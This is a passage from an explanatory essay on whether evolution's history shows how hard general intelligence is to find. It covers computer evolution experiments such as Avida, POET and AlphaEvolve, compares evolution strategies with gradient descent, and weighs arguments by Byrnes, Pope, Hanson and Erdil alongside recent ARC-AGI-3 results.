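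The comparison somewhat understates the computation behind AI, because evolution's total includes every failed lineage, whereas Grok 4's figure covers one model and leaves out the experiments that led to it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that AI companies use a great deal of computation on such experiments. It also notes that Grok 4 did not seem much better than smaller models, so FLOP doesn't reliably indicate ability even among similar systems.

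### Why the anchor is a loose upper bound at most

Evolution's total is at best an upper bound on the computation needed to find general intelligence, and the amount needed could be smaller by any factor. The gap of 14 orders of magnitude between Grok 4 and the anchor is therefore no evidence that general intelligence is far away, though it does show that nobody will soon get there by copying evolution neuron for neuron.

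The total could also not be enough, for reasons that differ in how much they matter. An environment that takes a lot of computation to simulate, or a more detailed model of neurons, would raise the requirement by a finite amount, perhaps ten orders of magnitude in the case of neurons, and a higher estimate could allow for that. Luck is harder to allow for. Unless there is a limit on how improbable our evolution was, there is no limit on how much computation it would take to repeat it reliably. The biological record limits that improbability mainly for the steps after the first complex animals. More computation also wouldn't answer Lin's objection, because it doesn't help a program that can't represent a working design.

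Engineers can avoid part of the problem of luck by starting with what evolution has already found. However improbable the first neuron was, they already have artificial neurons, layered networks and learning rules. But these copies help only if they include whatever made the originals useful.

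## What has evolution run on computers found?

Nobody can rerun evolution at nature's scale, but programmers have run much smaller versions since the 1960s. They know exactly what each run started with and which abilities it rewarded, and they can change either one and repeat the run.

### One generation, step by step

Suppose a genetic algorithm has to find the right settings for six switches, and a candidate earns one point for each correct switch. The answer is 110101, but the program has access only to the scores.

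| Candidate | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A: 100100 | 4 | Survives |
| B: 010001 | 4 | Survives |
| C: 110010 | 3 | Dies |
| D: 001010 | 0 | Dies |

The program makes two children to fill the empty places. One takes its first switch from A and the rest from B, giving 110001, which scores 5. The other takes its first switch from B and the rest from A, and then a random mutation flips its last switch, giving 000101, which scores 4. After one generation, the best score has risen from 4 to 5 and the average from 2.75 to 4.25.

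Progress is quick because every correct switch earns a point, which makes the fitness landscape smooth.

Hannun writes that the designer of an evolutionary algorithm normally has to supply a way to encode candidates, a formula that scores them, and a procedure for reproduction. He suspects that poor choices of these may explain why such algorithms had brought only limited improvements to machine learning by 2021.

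In neuroevolution, the candidates are artificial neural networks. A network's weights are numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron affects the next. The simplest method treats the list of weights as the genome and mutates it by adding a small random number to each weight. A genetic algorithm from 2017 handled up to about four million weights this way, according to *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025).

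Evolving a network's wiring requires mutations that add parts. In NEAT, a method that Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, every network starts with its inputs connected straight to its outputs. One kind of mutation adds a connection, and another inserts a new neuron into an existing connection. A new neuron often makes the network worse until evolution has adjusted its weights, and most new structures would die out before they became useful if they had to compete against all the other networks. NEAT therefore has networks compete mainly against others with similar wiring.

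### A hard function evolves in Avida

The organisms in Avida are short computer programs that copy themselves. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used them to trace how a complex ability evolved, with a complete record of its ancestry.

Each organism's genome was a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. The researchers wrote the ancestor by hand. Of its 50 instructions, 15 copied the genome and 35 did nothing. Each population began with 3,600 copies of this ancestor. A copying error occurred about once every four or five births. Each newborn replaced a neighbour or its parent.

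Organisms used energy to execute instructions, so those with more energy reproduced faster. They could multiply their supply by reading strings of 32 binary digits and outputting the correct result of a logic function. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. Every other function required a combination of NANDs, and the reward doubled with each additional NAND a function needed.

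| Functions | NAND operations needed | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 3 | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

EQU, the hardest, gives 1 wherever the two inputs match. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. No single mutation in the ancestor produces even the easiest function, yet almost half the populations evolved EQU within about 16,000 generations. The researchers then changed the rewards:

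| Functions that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations that could earn energy only from EQU never evolved it, even though they tried an average of 21.5 million genotypes each, compared with 12.2 million in populations also rewarded for simpler functions. This doesn't prove they never could, since with a true success rate of 6%, all 50 populations would still fail about one time in twenty. But the rewards for simpler functions clearly made a large difference. No particular simpler function was essential, because EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 combinations of missing rewards.

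In the population that the researchers examined most closely, the logic function EQU appeared after 111 mutational steps, of which 45 were beneficial, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. EQU depended on 35 instructions, 22 of which the organism also needed for simpler functions. The step just before EQU had destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. The lineage got past this drop in fitness because one more mutation occurred before the harmful one died out.

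Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that rewarding the steps towards EQU made it too easy to reach, and replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates. This is a good answer to doubts that selection can build complex features, but it doesn't establish how often such intermediates occur in nature. The experimenters chose nine functions that share a building block and set very large rewards for them. Because the rewards multiply, an organism that performed all nine received $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, times the energy of one with an equally long genome that performed none. By comparison, an animal with a slightly better brain might gain a few per cent.

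### Why artificial worlds stop producing new complexity

Avida gave organisms no energy for functions beyond EQU, so its populations were under little selection pressure to evolve anything more complex. Researchers in open-ended evolution try to build systems that keep producing new complexity without a final goal.

The ecologist Thomas Ray first ran such a system, Tierra, in 1990. It had no list of rewarded functions. Programs competed for memory and processor time, and those that left more copies became more common. The program Ray started with had 80 instructions. Parasites with 45 instructions soon evolved. They had lost their own copying code and used their neighbours' instead. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved that exploited the parasites. But programs in Tierra usually succeeded by becoming shorter and copying faster, and new kinds of organism eventually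 stopped appearing.

In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures whose bodies and nervous systems changed together. One genome described both a body of jointed blocks and the circuit that moved its joints. Sims scored the creatures on swimming, walking, jumping or following a light, and had them compete for possession of a cube. A run of 100 generations with a population of 300 took about three hours on a computer with 32 processors. Computers are now vastly faster, but creatures evolved in similar worlds have not become correspondingly more capable.

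In 2016, Nick Cheney and his colleagues proposed that a creature's circuit adapts to the body it has, so a change to the body usually makes the creature clumsy, even if the new body could eventually do better. This would explain why the population settles on a body early and then improves only the way it moves. NEAT tries to avoid the same difficulty with new neurons.

POET, which Rui Wang and his colleagues at Uber described in 2019, evolves the environment too, in this case obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. The program mutates the courses, keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and tries walkers from one course on another. Some walkers mastered courses on which direct training had failed, after developing a better gait on other courses. However, the courses could contain only the kinds of obstacle the programmers provided, and the walkers'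 bodies could do little except walk. A later version with more varied terrain produced new challenges for longer.

These systems stall partly because they run out of abilities worth having. Hannun notes that learning systems with fixed data and a fixed range of possible designs usually settle into a stable state. In nature, a new species becomes part of the environment of other species, which can eat it, infect it or escape from it. Tierra's parasites show that a little of this can happen in a computer, but one short program has few ways to affect another. Even in a richer world, selection may favour simplicity when the disadvantages of extra complexity outweigh its benefits, as they often do with brains.

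Hannun suggests letting the encoding, the scoring and the method of reproduction evolve along with the organisms. A programmer could go further and specify only simple physical rules from which reproduction might emerge. A search with so few built-in assumptions would need far more computation, however.

### Simulated eyes

Evolution on computers has been more successful when researchers have used it to study one organ. In *What if eye...?* (2025), Tiwary, Young and colleagues evolved eyes for simulated animals. Their co-author Dan-Eric Nilsson also co-wrote the 1994 calculation of how long an eye should take to evolve.

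A genome in their simulation specifies the number, position and optics of the eyes and how much learning capacity the animal has, but not the weights of its neural network. Each animal learns the task from scratch by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase a reward. Its fitness is how well it performs the task. Because the network learns anew in each body, a change to an eye doesn't ruin a controller adapted to the old one. That may be why the method avoids the problem Cheney described.

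Every run began with a single eye that had one light receptor. When the task was to race through a maze, most populations evolved seven small eyes spread around the body, with four receptors each. When it was to tell food from poison, they evolved two forward-facing eyes with 225 receptors each. Both results took about 50 generations. The maze eyes resemble those of strepsipterans, an unusual group of insects, more than they resemble the compound eyes of bees. *What if eye...?* suggests that the simulation left out some of the effects that make compound eyes successful.

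In another experiment, only the pupil could change at first, and it shrank until the eye was nearly a pinhole, which produced a sharp but dark image. After 30 generations, the researchers let the optics mutate too. Performance dipped because the first lenses had random shapes. After generation 50, the lenses became well focused, which allowed a sharp image with a wide pupil. By generation 130, the animals were finding food reliably.

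Here blind variation and selection found a path to the eye, whereas Nilsson and Pelger had laid one out in advance. The search was still much easier than the one in nature, because the genome already had entries for the shape and refractive index of an optical element, and these described the finished eye directly rather than how an embryo would grow it.

The nervous system also evolved much less than the eyes did. Each extra eye came with its own small network to process its signals, and the researchers varied network size themselves to measure its effects. Larger networks improved performance only up to a limit set by the eyes' sharpness. This supports the idea that eyes and brains need to grow together, but it doesn't show a brain evolving from a few neurons. *Paleoinspired Vision* (2024), which simulates the evolution of colour vision, describes its method as hypothesis testing rather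 than a literal replay of history, and the same description fits this experiment.

### When a language model writes the mutations

Most random changes to a computer program break it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has language models write the changes instead. A user supplies a working program and an automatic test. The models receive some earlier programs with their scores and propose edits. The test scores the edited programs, and AlphaEvolve keeps good and varied ones to give the models in the next round.

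AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20%.

Google hasn't published the total computation behind these results. It reports that thousands of proposals can be enough, whereas FunSearch, an earlier system of the same kind, used millions. ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI released in September 2025, needed about 150 proposals to improve on the best known packing of 26 circles in a square. The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, evolves the code of a programming assistant. It raised the assistant's score on a set of real software repairs from 20% to 50% without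 changing the language model inside it.

These searches are short because so many of the model's proposed edits are good. Suppose one random edit in a billion improves a program, while one in a thousand of the model's edits does. The model then makes the search a million times shorter. Its edits are better because it was trained on an enormous amount of human writing and code. AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence that selection can improve on what a trained model would produce in one attempt, but it provides little evidence about whether evolution could have produced the model.

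### Evolving the weights of large models

Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1970s, have recently worked on the weights of the language models themselves. In each generation, Qiu and colleagues made 30 copies of a model, added different random noise to the weights of each, and scored the copies on a task. They then changed the original's weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}Z_n\varepsilon_n.$$

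Here $N$ is the number of copies, $\varepsilon_n$ is the noise in copy $n$, $Z_n$ is how far that copy's score was above or below the average, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. A weight therefore tends to rise if it was higher in the copies that did well.

The task was Countdown, in which the model has to reach a target such as 950 by doing arithmetic with given numbers such as 100, 50, 6 and 3. The table gives the share of problems solved by three of the seven models they tested:

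| Model (number of weights) | Before | Best result with reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7 billion) | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1 (8 billion) | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Surprisingly, 30 copies are enough. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated how accurately such a search estimates the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights raise the score fastest. For a block of $m\times n$ weights and $N$ random directions, the average squared error is about $mn/N$ times the squared length of the gradient. A $4096\times 4096$ block has nearly 17 million weights, so with 30 directions the average squared error is about 560,000 times the gradient's squared length.

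The search can still work because the model has already been trained. According to *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), other researchers found that the landscape for tuning a trained model curves strongly in only a few directions. Noise in the other directions therefore barely lowers the task score.

Selection for one task may erode broad competence that a model already had. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared an evolution strategy with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. After 500 rounds, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about a thousand times as far from their starting values as GRPO had. The paper suggests that this is why the tuned models lost earlier abilities.

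Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made much larger populations practical with a method called EGGROLL, which builds the noise for a block of weights from short lists of random numbers. A block of 17 million weights can need only 8,192 random numbers. They raised a trained model with 14 billion weights from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, in 12 hours on 32 graphics processors. Kaya and Hashemi then changed the method to test each direction once instead of twice. Their version did significantly better in the same running time in 11 of 14 comparisons.

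Sarkar and colleagues also evolved a small language model from random weights, the closest of these experiments to a simple start. They varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576, and large populations did far better. The best result was 3.40 bits per byte of text, where a lower score means the model predicts the next character better. Plain gradient descent, which calculates the useful direction for every weight instead of estimating it from random trials, scored 3.58 on a small network of a different design. The largest population took about 180 times as many processor-hours as that run. Guessing at random would score 8, but 3.40 is still poor, because gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, typically needs only about 3 bits per byte of English.

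### Has anything evolved broad competence from a simple start?

Evolution run on computers has not yet produced a system that started simple and came to do many different things. Systems that started simple acquired only narrow skills, and those that can do many different things inherited most of their ability from a language model.

| System | What people or earlier training supplied | What evolved |
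|---|---|---|
| Avida | A program that copies itself, and nine graded rewards | Logic functions |
| Tierra | A program that copies itself | Parasites, resistance and shorter programs |
| Sims's creatures | Blocks, circuit parts, simulated physics and a score | Bodies and circuits for moving about |
| POET | A two-legged body, a network and types of obstacle | Ways of walking, and the courses |
| Simulated eyes | A list of possible eye parts, a learning method and one task at a time | The number, position and optics of eyes |
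| AlphaEvolve | Models trained on human writing, a working program and a test | Better solutions to the given problem |
| Tuning by evolution strategy | A trained language model and a score | Better performance on one kind of task |
| EGGROLL from random weights | The network's design and human text to predict | Weak prediction of the next character |

Scale is part of the explanation. A population in Avida executed about 11 billion instructions in total, while the nervous systems that evolved are usually estimated to have performed around $10^{41}$ operations. We would expect a search that small to fall far short of general intelligence even if general intelligence were fairly easy to evolve. The experiments with small language models also show that a search that makes almost no progress with a small population can make some with a larger one.

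But most of these worlds wouldn't produce much more even if they ran a trillion times as long. Avida rewards only nine functions, so an organism that performs them all has no others to discover, and a POET walker would gain nothing from language. When Lenski's team removed the rewards for simpler functions, populations tried almost twice as many genotypes and still failed to evolve the most complex one. Poor environments are therefore the best-supported explanation for why the systems stall.

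Nobody has tested whether general intelligence is also intrinsically hard to evolve, because no experiment has combined a rich enough environment with a large enough search. Hannun proposes starting from a digital equivalent of simple multicellular life, which would skip billions of years of evolution and still leave organisms simple enough to model. The experiment would also skip whatever luck those years required, and it would need a world that keeps rewarding broader abilities, which may be as hard to design as the intelligence itself. The failures so far are weak evidence that brains are hard to find, but they count against the idea that copying, mutation and competition are enough to produce ever greater complexity in any world, since Tierra had all three and did not produce it.

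## What does evolution's success show about how soon machine learning could reach general intelligence?

Developers trained the most capable AI systems mainly by gradient descent, not by evolution. Gradient descent changes every parameter of a neural network slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error. Before we can use evolution as a guide to how soon machine learning could reach general intelligence, we need to know which part of machine learning evolution resembles.

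### What each process changes and what it keeps

| | Evolution | Learning within a lifetime | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes | Connections between neurons | The weights of an artificial network |
| Feedback | Roughly one result per life: how many young the animal leaves | A stream of rewards, surprises and mistakes | A separate correction for every weight, from each batch of examples |
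| What lasts | The genes of animals that reproduce | Nothing, unless other animals learn it | Everything, since engineers can copy the weights exactly |

A gazelle with slightly better eyesight may leave more young, or it may die of an infection at six months. But its brain gets feedback every time the gazelle misjudges a jump.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) gives a rough estimate of how much faster people learn than species evolve. If a human brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection completes one round. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but people pass some of their learning on through culture. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 lasts, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. One brain's update is hard to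 compare with a round of selection across a whole species, but the gap is so large that the comparison could be badly wrong and culture would still advance much faster.

Erdil (2024) argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that the genome is too small for evolution to have done the equivalent of setting a network's weights. Evolution instead found a design for the network and a way to train it, and each brain sets its own connections during life. On this view, a training run corresponds to a childhood, and evolution corresponds to the research done before the run. The billions of years evolution took may therefore be evidence of how hard it is to design a good learner, but not of how long that learner needs to train.

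Erdil estimates that a brain performs $10^{23}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP by about age 30. That is well below Cotra's estimate for a childhood, and at most a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. AI systems also learn from far more data than any person sees. Because these systems were still less capable than people overall in late 2024, Erdil inferred that the brain must use some better algorithms.

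### Why gradients help when there are many parameters

Suppose a network has $n$ parameters, each 1 above its ideal value, and its error is the sum of the squared distances from those values. The error starts at $n$. The gradient for each parameter is 2, so subtracting a quarter of the gradient moves every parameter halfway to its ideal value. This single step cuts the error to $n/4$, however many parameters the network has.

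Random variation instead adds a random number of typical size $s$ to every parameter. About half of these changes go the right way and half go the wrong way, so they mostly cancel. The error changes by roughly

$$2s\sqrt{n}\,Z+s^2n,$$

where $Z$ is a random number from a standard bell curve, and a negative total is an improvement. With 10,000 parameters and $s=0.5$, the first term is typically about 100 in either direction, while the second adds 2,500. Practically every mutant is worse.

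Mutations therefore have to be smaller. If $s=1/\sqrt n$, the error changes by about $2Z+1$, so about 31% of mutations reduce it. If we keep only those, the error falls by an average of about 0.4 per trial, however large the network. Provided the mutations keep shrinking as the error does, removing three quarters of the error takes about 3.5 trials per parameter.

| Parameters | Trials with random variation | Gradient steps |
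|---|---|---|
| 100 | 350 | 1 |
| 1 million | 3.5 million | 1 |
| 1 billion | 3.5 billion | 1 |

A gradient step takes roughly three times as much computation as a trial, because the program has to work backwards through the network after scoring it. This threefold difference is negligible compared with a factor of a billion.

Real networks are much harder to train than this one and need many thousands of gradient steps. Random variation can also do better than it does in the table when only a few directions matter, as in the experiments that tuned a trained language model with 30 copies. But the example shows why engineers don't need a population as large as a planet's to adjust a billion numbers.

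The advantage of gradient descent has limits. A program can calculate a gradient only if it has a formula that connects each parameter to the error, and no such formula connects a gazelle's genes to the number of its young. A gradient also gives only the best direction from the network's current position, and it gives no direction if small changes don't affect the error. Avida's populations faced a similar problem when they could earn energy only from the hardest function. Gradient descent greatly reduces the computation needed to follow a smooth path, but someone still has to supply a task and a network for which such a path exists.

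### Will people design the learning algorithm?

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) expects people to do that work themselves. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) He compares the genome to the code that programmers write, childhood to the training run, and an adult's thinking to the behaviour of the trained network. The comparison includes no process like evolution because programmers write the code instead.

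Byrnes's case is partly historical. The Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't develop their aircraft by selecting among generations of variants. People also wrote the well-known learning algorithms, apart from a few adjustable settings. Byrnes thinks this makes sense because automated search works best on programs that are quick to run but too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm rests on a few general principles but may take weeks to run on a supercomputer, so it suits automated search less well.

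That slowness is his strongest argument. If every candidate has to learn about the world from scratch before anyone can score it, a single trial could take months. A project could then gain perhaps dozens of bits of information from its trials, which is enough to adjust some settings but far too little to invent an algorithm that no programmer had thought of.

A commenter on the essay objected that an evolutionary search by Co-Reyes and colleagues had already rediscovered temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns from changes in its own predictions. Byrnes replied that the search had supplied only one formula of at most 104 bits, to be used with what would be thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also made sure that their search could express existing methods. Byrnes's reply seems right, and it shows that people had done much of the design beforehand.

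Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that an automated search had already found a kind of learning algorithm. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Gradient descent produced that ability without anyone writing it by hand. Byrnes granted the point "in a sense", but doubted that such learning would be enough for AGI, because the trained model couldn't keep extending its knowledge without further training.

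He also has an explanation for why evolution took so long. An animal could have a learning algorithm capable of general intelligence and never reach it, because general intelligence also depends on brain size, what the brain finds rewarding, and whether there is a culture to learn from. Early humans had little reason to share ideas unless others were listening, or to listen unless others were sharing, whereas a programmer can give a machine a large collection of books to learn from at the start.

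### Evolution's wasteful outer loop

Pope was arguing against the "sharp left turn", a prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead of what its training had produced until then. People who make this prediction often point to humans, who went from stone tools to spacecraft with little genetic change. Pope thinks this leap happened because, until then, nearly everything a brain learned through its billion updates was lost when it died. Once culture preserved even a small part of that learning, progress became enormously faster.

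Unlike evolution, AI developers put most of their computation into a single large training run and keep the resulting weights. They can use much smaller runs to plan it. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Researchers have also tried nesting one learning loop inside another. In one well-known method, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer loop, but a later team removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance.

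If Pope is right, engineers already avoid the waste that culture stopped for humans. In that case, there is little reason to expect general intelligence to take long just because evolution did, or to arrive suddenly just because the final stretch from ape to human was short. He accepts that progress could still become very fast for other reasons, such as AI systems speeding up AI research. However, his argument is about speed, and if a good design is rare, even a search that wastes nothing may take a long time to find it.

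### Research is also a search

Machine learning resembles evolution in that engineers vary designs, test them and keep what works. An AI company tries many versions of a network before it commits to a large training run, and rivals copy the successful ones. Unlike evolution, though, a researcher can guess why a design failed and can quickly combine ideas from unrelated sources.

The number of trials limits how much this search can discover by itself. A company that runs 10,000 experiments, each with a yes-or-no result, gains at most 10,000 bits of information, about as much as in 200 words of plain text. That may be plenty if a good learning algorithm has a short description and researchers already know roughly what to look for, but it is far too little if the algorithm has a million parts that each need separate adjustment.

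How soon machine learning could reach general intelligence depends a lot on how much design evolution put into the brain. It is widely accepted that a newborn's brain has some built-in structure. Byrnes accepts that people are born with a tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others, and that several parts of the brain learn in different ways. He guesses that specifying the main connections between regions of the neocortex would take hundreds or low thousands of bits, not millions. One of his critics expects the inner workings of those regions to be far more complex, and thinks automated training will have to find that structure because people won't be able to write it.

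Evolution may therefore have given people learning biases that machines lack, which would explain why people need less data. Engineers may not have to rediscover those biases, since extra data can often make up for a worse learner. Extra data are easy to get for written English, but much harder to get for repairing a car.

Some evidence suggests that a machine can solve narrow problems without much data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition in abstract visual puzzles, describes networks of only 7 million parameters that reached competitive scores without earlier training on other material. However, these networks solve only one family of puzzles, and people chose the puzzles and designed the networks.

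### Does general intelligence need a large set of tools?

Robin Hanson suspects that general intelligence has no single underlying principle for engineers to discover. He compares the brain to the chemistry of a single-celled organism, which can live in many environments because it makes many more enzymes than it needs in any one of them. The surplus takes a lot of resources to make, but it gives the cell many ways to do the same job, so a mutation can alter one pathway without killing it. He illustrates this with small circuits of logic gates. A few gates may be enough for a task, but a circuit with several times as many is much easier to improve by random changes.

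Hanson describes a general brain as a very large set of tools that can be combined in many ways. Evolution searches some of the combinations, a growing child others, and a culture still more. This fits the fact that people can recover many abilities after brain damage, sometimes even after losing half the brain. Hanson adds that human brain structures remain close to those of other primates. He thinks the change may have been that our ancestors finally had enough tools, or good enough ones, to copy each other's behaviour reliably.

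If Hanson is right, machines should improve gradually as engineers collect more tools, with occasional jumps when a set becomes complete enough for an important job. Evolution's slow accumulation of tools would then suggest that machine learning could also take a long time, because no single idea could replace them. But engineers wouldn't have to make the tools one at a time, since gradient descent can produce many of them in a single training run if the training material is varied enough. This may be part of what happens in large language models. We can't easily test this, because nobody knows how to count the tools in a brain or a network.

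### Are the oldest abilities the hardest to engineer?

Evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on sight and movement and almost none on algebra, so we might expect algebra to be the easy part. The roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks argued this way in the 1980s and early 1990s. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", effective only because much older skills support it. In an earlier essay, *Robots That Rove*, he noted that vision alone takes about a billion neurons, while the smartest insects have a million in total.

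Brooks went further and claimed that most intelligent behaviour needs no concepts at all. Kirsh, in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, agreed that a creature can do a surprising amount without them. But he argued that some kinds of perception, learning and control require concepts, and that concepts make other kinds much simpler to compute. So an engineer who has built a good artificial insect may still have a large problem to solve.

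We can compare the claim with the order in which machines acquired some abilities:

| Ability | Age in evolution | When machines acquired it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying ten-digit numbers | New | 1950s |
| Beating the world chess champion | New | 1997 |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Very old | Rapid progress from about 2012 |
| Writing fluent English | New | Early 2020s |
| Solving long-open problems in mathematics | New | By July 2026, according to OpenAI |
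| Playing football with a body | Very old | Still hard in January 2026 |

The top and bottom of the table fit the claim well, but the middle doesn't. Machines learned to recognise objects before they could write a decent paragraph, although sight is far older than writing. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, points out that most of the ideas behind machine object recognition already existed when Moravec published his book. The success came after researchers began to use graphics processors, a change that had nothing to do with how long eyes took to evolve.

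Narayanan mainly objects that people choose their examples selectively. Noughts and crosses is easy for both machines and people, while predicting share prices and reading undeciphered scripts are hard for both. Researchers rarely discuss such tasks because they are either trivial or hopeless. That leaves only the tasks on which people and machines differ, so the comparison is bound to show a difference. He also doubts that "reasoning" is a single skill. The programs that impressed Moravec reasoned about stacking blocks, and similar programs failed on real-world problems, where reasoning depends on common sense.

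Erdil defends a narrower version of the claim, in which a task's age matters only if doing the task better also raised reproductive success. Otherwise there was no selection pressure to improve, however long evolution had. Basic communication is old, for example, but it improved little before humans, since there is little advantage in being the only good communicator in a species. Erdil adds that machines will master a task earlier if they can train on much more data than a person sees. This explains their early progress with language, but it also makes the rule more flexible and so harder to refute.

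Erdil's version did pass one test. In December 2024 he predicted that machines would take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science early, and the work of plumbers and surgeons later. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved old problems such as the cycle double cover conjecture. This fits Erdil's prediction, but it also fits Narayanan's suggestion that machines do best where they can get quick and accurate feedback, as they can from a proof checker.

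How long ago an ability evolved is at best a weak guide to how difficult it is to evolve, because evolution can be slow for other reasons too.

### How general are current systems?

GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model that solved problems in mathematics, did badly at simple video games. The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a set of tests in which players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

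OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for it, each with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that each model selects, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long sessions.

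Some reports compared the 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the lower score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with 62.7%. That is still a large improvement between two models from the same company. The size of the harness effect also shows that much of what looked like a lack of intelligence was a lack of memory, which engineers could supply without finding a better learner.

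Astra also learned quickly. With the Provider Adapter harness, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules, and used it to plan. It apparently did this without any change to its weights, which is evidence against Byrnes's doubt that a trained network can learn enough by itself. But the games are short, and Byrnes was asking for knowledge that keeps growing.

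According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people may later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas the real world is open-ended, and because it had made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. General intelligence, as defined here, requires learning across very many kinds of task, so the score is strong evidence of one important ability but leaves others untested, including physical ones.

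### Did machines find intelligence or copy it?

Systems like Astra might count as the second origin of intelligence that the biological record lacks. The observation selection effect doesn't apply to them, because people would exist to ask the question even if every AI project had failed. If engineers built such systems within decades, with far less computation than the evolution anchor, workable designs for intelligence may be common.

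However, the success of language models may show only that intelligence is easy to copy once it exists. The models train on an enormous amount of text by people, who were already intelligent. The Lucky Ancestor problem applies here too, since the models inherit a great deal from that text.

Someone who thinks intelligence is easy to find can reply that text contains the results of thinking but not how the brain produces them. Gradient descent started from random weights and had to find an arrangement that could produce similar results, so it did find a working design, even though people provided the examples. Byrnes, who was otherwise sceptical about GPT-3, took it as great evidence that a simple learning algorithm can build a common-sense model of the world.

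But the examples of human writing also reward intermediate steps toward the goal. A network that predicts text can first learn common words, then grammar, then facts, and later the steps of an argument, and each stage lowers its error. Intermediate rewards of this kind let Avida's populations evolve their hardest function, but evolution had to reach intelligence without them.

People depend on inherited knowledge too. Pope argues that human generality came mostly from culture, which gave each generation more to learn from than the last. If we discount a machine's abilities because it learned from books, we should also discount much of a physicist's. This is a good reply to the claim that machines merely copy, but it is weaker evidence about how rare intelligence is, because our ancestors began human culture without accumulated knowledge to learn from, and no machine has yet had to start without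 it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that training on human text produces general intelligence half the time if workable designs are common, and a quarter of the time if they are so rare that evolution found one by a fluke. Success would then double the odds that workable designs are common. If a machine trained without any human data had a one-half chance of success in the first case and a one-in-a-million chance in the second, its success would multiply those odds by 500,000. The two sides disagree mainly about the figure of a quarter. Someone who thinks the intelligence comes mostly from the text will put it close to a half, which makes success almost no evidence that workable designs are common, while someone who thinks it comes mostly from the network will put it much lower.

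Self-play comes closest to the stronger test. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone and beat the best existing programs. Like the small puzzle networks, AlphaZero shows that human examples are not always necessary. But people chose the games, and a board game provides a perfect simulator and a clear winner.

Whether evolution was lucky to find intelligence may not matter for a forecast, because engineers can use human writing either way. Someone who believes that brains like ours arise on one planet in $10^{1000}$ could reasonably expect general intelligence in machines within a few years, and someone who thinks they arise on most planets with life could expect it to take a century. The recent jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores is better evidence about the next few years than anything in the fossil record, although one set of games is narrow evidence for predicting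 a date.

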